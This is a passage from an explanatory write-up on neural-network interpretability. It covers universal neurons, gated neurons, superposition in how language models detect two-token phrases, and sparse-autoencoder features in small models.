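Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, 2024) looked for neurons that several models had learned independently, rather than starting from a list of sequences. At each of two sizes, they used five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random starting point, and recorded activations on 100 million tokens. For every neuron in one model, they found the neuron in each of the other four whose activations correlated most closely with its own.

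With tens of thousands of neurons to choose from, some will match fairly well by chance. To allow for this, they repeated the search after randomly mixing the neurons in each layer of the other models. For each model, they subtracted the best correlation with a mixture from the best correlation with a real neuron, then averaged the differences over the four models to get the excess correlation. They called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5. In GPT-2 Medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (1.3%) qualified, compared with about 4% in GPT-2 Small.

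The most common universal neurons were unigram neurons, which respond to one word or part of a word and are mainly in the first two layers. Others respond to the previous token, for instance when it contains a comma, and are most common in layers 4 to 6. Prediction neurons, which become frequent after the halfway point, raise the logits of a coherent set of tokens, such as the years from 1700 to 2050. In the last layers, they are outnumbered by neurons that suppress such sets. These deeper models therefore handle the current token, the previous token and the prediction in different layers, whereas a trigram neuron in a one-layer model has to handle all three.

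None of this shows that trigram neurons are rare, because Gurnee and colleagues tested for single tokens. They wrote several hundred yes-or-no labels, such as whether a token is in capitals, and calculated how much of the variance in a neuron's activation v each label y explained:

share explained = 1 − [(1 − β) · var(v | y = 0) + β · var(v | y = 1)] / var(v),

where β is the fraction of tokens for which the label is true. To find previous-token neurons, they shifted the labels by one position. They did not combine a label for the current token with one for the token before it.

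Suppose a neuron's activation is 1 on "ice cream" and 0 everywhere else. If 30% of " cream" tokens follow " ice", the label for " cream" explains about 30% of the variance. If " cream" comes after 10% of " ice" tokens, the shifted label for " ice" explains about 10%. A label for the pair would explain all of it, but without that label the neuron seems to match nothing well. A "San Francisco" neuron, however, would look like an ordinary unigram neuron, because nearly every " Francisco" follows " San".

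Gurnee and colleagues' method for finding prediction neurons is more useful for item 1.3, because it needs only the weights. If a neuron promotes a handful of tokens, most of its effects on the vocabulary are near zero and a few are large and positive, so their distribution has high kurtosis (heavy tails) and positive skew. Sorting the neurons of gelu-1l by these two statistics would produce a shortlist in seconds. Negative skew is worth checking too, because it can reveal neurons that suppress a set of tokens. Gurnee and colleagues noticed that these neurons fire far more often when the next token belongs to the suppressed set, perhaps to temper an overconfident prediction. A neuron could therefore fire on "ice cream" and make " sundae" less likely.

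### Gated neurons

Many newer models, including Llama, Gemma and OLMo, have neurons that don't fit an on/off test. Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, present a tool for examining them. A gated neuron computes two weighted sums of the residual stream, g and i, and its activation is

Swish(g) · i, where Swish(g) = g / (1 + exp(−g)).

Swish resembles ReLU but dips slightly below zero when g is negative. The activation can therefore be positive or negative, and is almost never exactly zero. A positive value can come from two positive sums or two negative ones. GLUScope shows separate example texts for each of the four combinations of signs.

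A neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B whose output promotes "again" shows why this is needed. Its largest positive activations, up to 3.48, occur when both sums are positive, and Gerstner and Schütze could find no pattern in those texts. When both sums are negative, the activation never exceeds 1.58, but most of the strongest examples are places where "again" is the right next word or a plausible one, often just after "once". A site like Neuroscope, which ranks texts by activation, would not have shown these examples.

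The one-layer models in Nanda's problem have no gated neurons, so the search procedure works for them unchanged. Someone searching for trigram neurons in a current model with gated neurons would have to repeat the reading and testing for each combination of signs. They might also find more trigram neurons, because a gated neuron multiplies its two sums. If " ice" contributed to the first sum and " cream" to the second, the neuron would respond strongly only when both were present.

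## When many neurons share the recognition of a phrase

A model with a separate neuron for every phrase would soon run out of neurons. The one-layer model gelu-1l has 2,048, while a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion ordered pairs. Most of those pairs never occur in real text, but the common ones alone far outnumber the neurons. Gurnee and colleagues make a similar point about people's full names, which take at least two tokens each. GPT-3 has about 5 million neurons and has probably learned about more people than that.

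Superposition can let a model recognize more phrases than it has neurons. Several neurons respond to each phrase, and each neuron responds to many phrases. Suppose every phrase activates three neurons in gelu-1l. There are about 1.4 billion ways to choose three, so every phrase can have a different set. With 100,000 phrases, each neuron would respond to about 150 of them. None of the three neurons that respond to "ice cream" would be specific to that phrase, but no other phrase would activate all three.

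If each of the three neurons adds 2 to the logit of " sundae", the total boost after "ice cream" is 6. Each neuron also adds 2 to the continuations of its other phrases, but most of those tokens get a boost from only one of the three. " sundae" therefore gains 4 more than they do, which equals the boost from the single neuron in the earlier example. The wrong tokens still get some boost, and a one-layer model has no later layer to remove it.

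Training can favour shared neurons even without superposition. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) considers a model with a single on/off neuron and four equally common contexts, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires in only one context, the model predicts the next token with certainty there and guesses among three tokens in the other contexts. Its average loss (the negative log probability of the correct token) is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires in two contexts, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.69. Bricken and colleagues also trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, and the neurons still responded to unrelated things. The same may happen in solu-1l, whose activation function also discourages neurons from firing together.

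### Why phrases rarely collide

Overlapping features can interfere with one another in two ways. Suppose features A and B overlap, so that a neuron reading A gets 1 from A and 0.4 from B. A bias of −0.4 followed by a ReLU gives these results:

| Features present | Input to the neuron | After bias and ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 1 | 0.6 |
| B only | 0.4 | 0 |
| A and B | 1.4 | 1 |

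When only B is present, the neuron can respond as if A were present. Gurnee and colleagues call this alternating interference, and a threshold removes it. When both are present, the neuron should give the same reading for A as when A is alone, but the reading is 1 in one case and 0.6 in the other. This is simultaneous interference, and the threshold doesn't remove it.

Two different token pairs can't end at the same position, so "ice cream" and "prime factors" never interfere by occurring together. Rarity also reduces interference between features that can occur together. If two independent features each occur on one token in 1,000, just one of them appears on about two tokens in 1,000, but both appear on only one in a million. Two tokens are also enough to identify a phrase, whereas a neuron that detects French has to add up many small clues. Interference is still possible, because a phrase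 can coincide with a feature of another kind, such as the text being a recipe, or with a longer phrase that ends in the same words.

### Compound words in Pythia

Gurnee and colleagues looked for this kind of sharing in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They chose 21 two-word phrases that mean something different from their separate words, including "social security", "prime factors" and "blood pressure". They excluded pairs in which either word predicted the other at least 30% of the time, which ruled out pairs like "San Francisco".

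The dataset for each phrase had 2,000 short excerpts ending with the phrase, 4,000 ending with its first word followed by a different second word, and 4,000 ending with its second word after a different first word. Simple classifiers, called probes, were then trained to distinguish excerpts ending with the phrase from the others using one or a few neurons. Many individual neurons were each enough to do this almost perfectly.

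However, the same neurons fired on many unrelated phrases in a wider range of text. The probes could not show this because every excerpt contained at least one word of the phrase. For example, neuron 111 in layer 1 of the smallest model fires on "prime factors" but also on "International Coven", presumably the start of "International Covenant".

In 10 billion tokens of training text, 16 of the neuron's 20 strongest activations were on "he" in German words beginning "Schönhe", such as "Schönheit" (beauty). Someone who read only those examples would probably conclude instead that the neuron detects part of a German word.

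Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in one layer that each respond to "social security" and mostly ignore either word alone. Each neuron also responds to many other inputs, sometimes more strongly, but these inputs differ from neuron to neuron. As a result, the sum of the three activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other token combination the researchers observed. They believe this was the first example of neurons in superposition in a real language model. Later layers could recover the phrase by adding the three activations, but this result doesn't show that they do.

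Three neurons may also be too few. For a typical phrase, between one and five neurons stood out, but the rest of the layer's 50 best also did well. Adding neurons to the probe kept improving its predictions up to a point. Single neurons still recognised the phrases better than random mixtures of neurons did, so recognition is not spread evenly across the layer.

The large input weights and negative biases of early neurons, described earlier, are the other evidence for sharing. An appendix by Gurnee and colleagues explains the connection with a geometric construction. Place n features at equal distances around a circle of radius α, and let one ReLU neuron read each feature. When feature i is present, the neuron for feature j receives

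α² cos(2π(i − j)/n) + b.

The neuron for the correct feature should give 1, and its nearest neighbours should give 0. This requires α² = 1/(1 − cos(2π/n)) and b = −α² cos(2π/n). All the other neurons then receive negative inputs and also give 0.

| Number of features in two dimensions | Length of each weight vector (α) | Bias (b) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.2 | −0.4 |
| 20 | 4.5 | −19.4 |
| 100 | 22.5 | −505.8 |

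Two dimensions can therefore hold any number of mutually exclusive features if the weights and biases are large enough, but this arrangement is sensitive to error. With 100 features, shrinking the stored vector by 0.2% is enough to keep the correct neuron from activating.

The construction has as many neurons as features, so it explains how the residual stream could store many phrases but not how a few neurons could detect them. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the weight pattern as suggestive. They expect a similar mechanism to work with fewer neurons than features, but have not shown that it does.

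### A German neuron that controls German phrases

A model can also use context to separate phrases that share neurons. For example, once it has detected whether a text is in German, it can stop its German phrase detectors from responding to English. *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models* suggests that neuron 669 in layer 3 of Pythia 70M, the German neuron described earlier, has this role.

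To test the neuron, the researchers fixed its activation at its average on English text. This raised the fully trained model's loss on German parliamentary debates by more than 10%. They then separated the neuron's direct effect on the logits from its effect through later layers. To measure the direct effect, they fixed the neuron but gave all later components their original activations. To measure the indirect effect, they left the neuron alone and gave the later components their activations from the run in which it was fixed.

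The neuron's direct effect was to make common German tokens more likely. But for 189 German trigrams, most of the damage came through later layers. To confirm that these were trigrams, the researchers placed each one after 20 random common German tokens, so that a longer passage couldn't explain the prediction. They selected trigrams that depended strongly on the neuron, so the result doesn't show how many German phrases work this way.

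The model learned both the trigrams and the German neuron around the tenth saved snapshot. Around then, 229 neurons became able to distinguish German from English well, but most soon lost the ability. Oddly, the trigrams began to depend on neuron 669 only after about snapshot 30. By the end of training, holding the neuron fixed more than doubled the loss on the trigrams, although the model had hardly improved at predicting them in the meantime.

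The model comes to depend on the German neuron even though the neuron doesn't improve its predictions. The researchers suspect this happens because the neuron reduces interference by preventing phrase detectors from activating on unrelated text, but they did not test this. They also note that the phrase detectors in later layers don't correspond to individual neurons. These detectors are therefore weaker examples of trigram neurons than the phrase "late-layer neurons" suggests.

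### From an athlete's name to a sport

Neither study explains in detail how a group of neurons turns two tokens into a prediction. In 2023, Google DeepMind's interpretability team attempted this for athletes' names. In the language model they studied, five MLP layers take the sum of a first-name vector and a surname vector and produce a signal for baseball, basketball or American football. These layers alone gave the right sport for 86% of names in a filtered set. Like "ice cream → sundae", the task requires combining two tokens, because the fact that Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both played basketball doesn't mean that someone named Michael Duncan did.

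The simplest hypothesis that allowed for superposition was that each neuron recognises several athletes. A neuron for both Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan would compute "(Michael or Tim) and (Duncan or Jordan)". It would also fire on at least one of "Michael Duncan" and "Tim Jordan", because its inputs add up, so the two swapped names together give it the same total input as the two real ones.

Such errors could average out over many neurons. Suppose neuron 1 responds to Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan, neuron 2 to Michael Jordan and the footballer Tom Brady, and neuron 3 to Michael Jordan and the baseball player Babe Ruth. Each neuron adds 1 to every sport its athletes play.

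| Name | Neurons that fire | Basketball | Football | Baseball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | 1, 2 and 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Michael Duncan | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Michael Brady | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The real athlete's name produces a strong signal for the right sport, while the invented names produce weak ones. The name "Tim Duncan" would activate a different set of neurons.

The team tested three predictions of this hypothesis, and all three failed:

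- If every neuron reads the names directly, the five layers should work independently. But blocking the connections between them made the predictions significantly worse, especially the connections from the first of the five.
- If neurons recognise the athlete, the same ones should matter for every fact about him. The team ablated neurons one at a time and measured the effect on nine facts about Michael Jordan. The neurons that mattered for one fact were mostly not those that mattered for another. The only moderate correlation was between two facts whose answers were years.
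- If each neuron combines the names itself, the combined effect should arise at its GELU. The team measured this with the four-phrase score described earlier, applied to names. For the median athlete, only about 23% of the combined effect arose in the GELUs of the neurons that passed it on directly. Earlier layers had already done much of the combining.

The last test involved many subjective choices, and the team cautioned against giving it too much weight. The first test's result might instead arise because an early layer makes a fixed change to the names that later layers rely on. Together, though, the tests make the simple hypothesis hard to defend for this model.

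Google DeepMind's alternative was "hash and lookup". Early layers would scramble each name so that Michael Jordan no longer resembled other Michaels, and later layers would match the scrambled names to sports. The early layers did break up the additive structure of the names, scoring about 60–70% on a scale where 100% means that swapped names look no more related to the originals than random names do. Layers with shuffled weights scored only 20–40%. But if a pure version of the idea were right, the sport would be unreadable until the lookup began, and it instead became readable fairly gradually. A partial version remained possible, mainly because it was very hard to falsify.

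The team found one neuron with a clear role. It responded more to baseball players than to other athletes, and fixing its activation at its average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. But it also fired on "External" in "External Links". The team concluded that they had mostly failed at their ambitious goal of reverse engineering the computation.

The failure is weaker evidence about one-layer models than it seems, because hash and lookup needs at least two MLP layers and gelu-1l has no earlier MLP to combine the tokens first. The hypothesis that failed in the deeper model is therefore the natural one to test in gelu-1l, where many neurons that each recognise several phrases could together boost " sundae".

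### Replacing neurons with features

If a phrase corresponds to a combination of neurons, researchers can look for the combination instead. Bricken and colleagues did this in a one-layer ReLU model with 512 neurons, using a sparse autoencoder. If x is the list of neuron activations at one position, the autoencoder computes features

fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ)

and uses them to reconstruct the activations:

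x ≈ b + Σ fᵢdᵢ.

wᵢ and cᵢ determine when feature i is active, and dᵢ is the feature's pattern of neuron activity. Training penalises reconstruction errors and the total activity of the features, so only a few features should be active at a time. The main version had 4,096 features, eight for every neuron, and was trained on 8 billion sets of activations.

To compare features with neurons, one of the researchers scored 412 activation ranges from 162 features and neurons without knowing which was which. He looked at examples from the whole range of activation, not just the strongest, and gave up to 14 points for a confident, specific explanation that fitted both the text and the tokens promoted. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, meaning he couldn't form any hypothesis. The gap is very large, although a single scorer from the research team is a limited test. In an automated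 comparison, Claude used written explanations to guess which tokens a feature or neuron would promote. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, where chance was 50%.

Some of the features look like what Nanda asked for. One feature, in a version with 16,384 features, predicts the "19" in "COVID-19". Another responds to "prime factors", one of the phrases from the Pythia study. Bricken and colleagues note that attention alone could in principle handle such trigrams, but the model also uses its MLP.

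The number of phrase features depends partly on the size of the autoencoder. With 512 features, one feature covered base64 text. With 4,096, three did, and larger autoencoders had many more. The 4,096 features preserved 79% of the MLP's contribution to the model's predictions, and the largest autoencoder, with 131,072 features, preserved 94.5%. Bricken and colleagues expect a long tail of further features, which seems likely to include features for rare phrases.

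In a comment published with Bricken and colleagues' study, Nanda reported similar results for a one-layer GELU model, including a feature for "and I". About 4% of the features corresponded closely to one neuron and another 4% to between two and ten. The other 92% were spread over many neurons. If phrases follow the same pattern, a few may have their own neurons, but most will not.

Bricken and colleagues tested when several features are active and what they promote in the model's output. Arabic script made up 81% of the tokens that activated one feature, but only 0.13% of the training data. Removing that feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic. These tests don't show how the model computes a feature from the tokens.

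Tracing that path is difficult when a feature depends on hundreds of neurons, each with its own nonlinear function. One approach is to linearise the MLP, replacing it with a straight-line approximation around a particular input:

feature(r) ≈ feature(r₀) + g · (r − r₀),

where r is the residual stream entering the MLP, r₀ is its value on the chosen text, and g is the feature's gradient there. The vector g plays the part of a single neuron's input weights. Researchers can then list how much each possible current token contributes, and how much each earlier token would contribute through each attention head.

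In a two-week project, researchers supervised by Nanda applied this method to gelu-1l. One of their features responds to "it is", especially after punctuation, and promotes "advised", "recommended" and "conceivable". The token " is" topped the current-token list, and the list for one attention head began with three variants of "it". This is probably the closest anyone has come to solving item 1.3, since it traces how two adjacent tokens lead to a plausible third in a one-layer model. But the feature is spread over many neurons, and the explanation is only approximate. A second head's list consisted of seemingly unrelated word fragments, although putting some of them before "it is" activated the feature more than putting an ordinary word there. For another feature, attention seemed hardly to matter in the approximation, but replacing the attention output changed the feature substantially.
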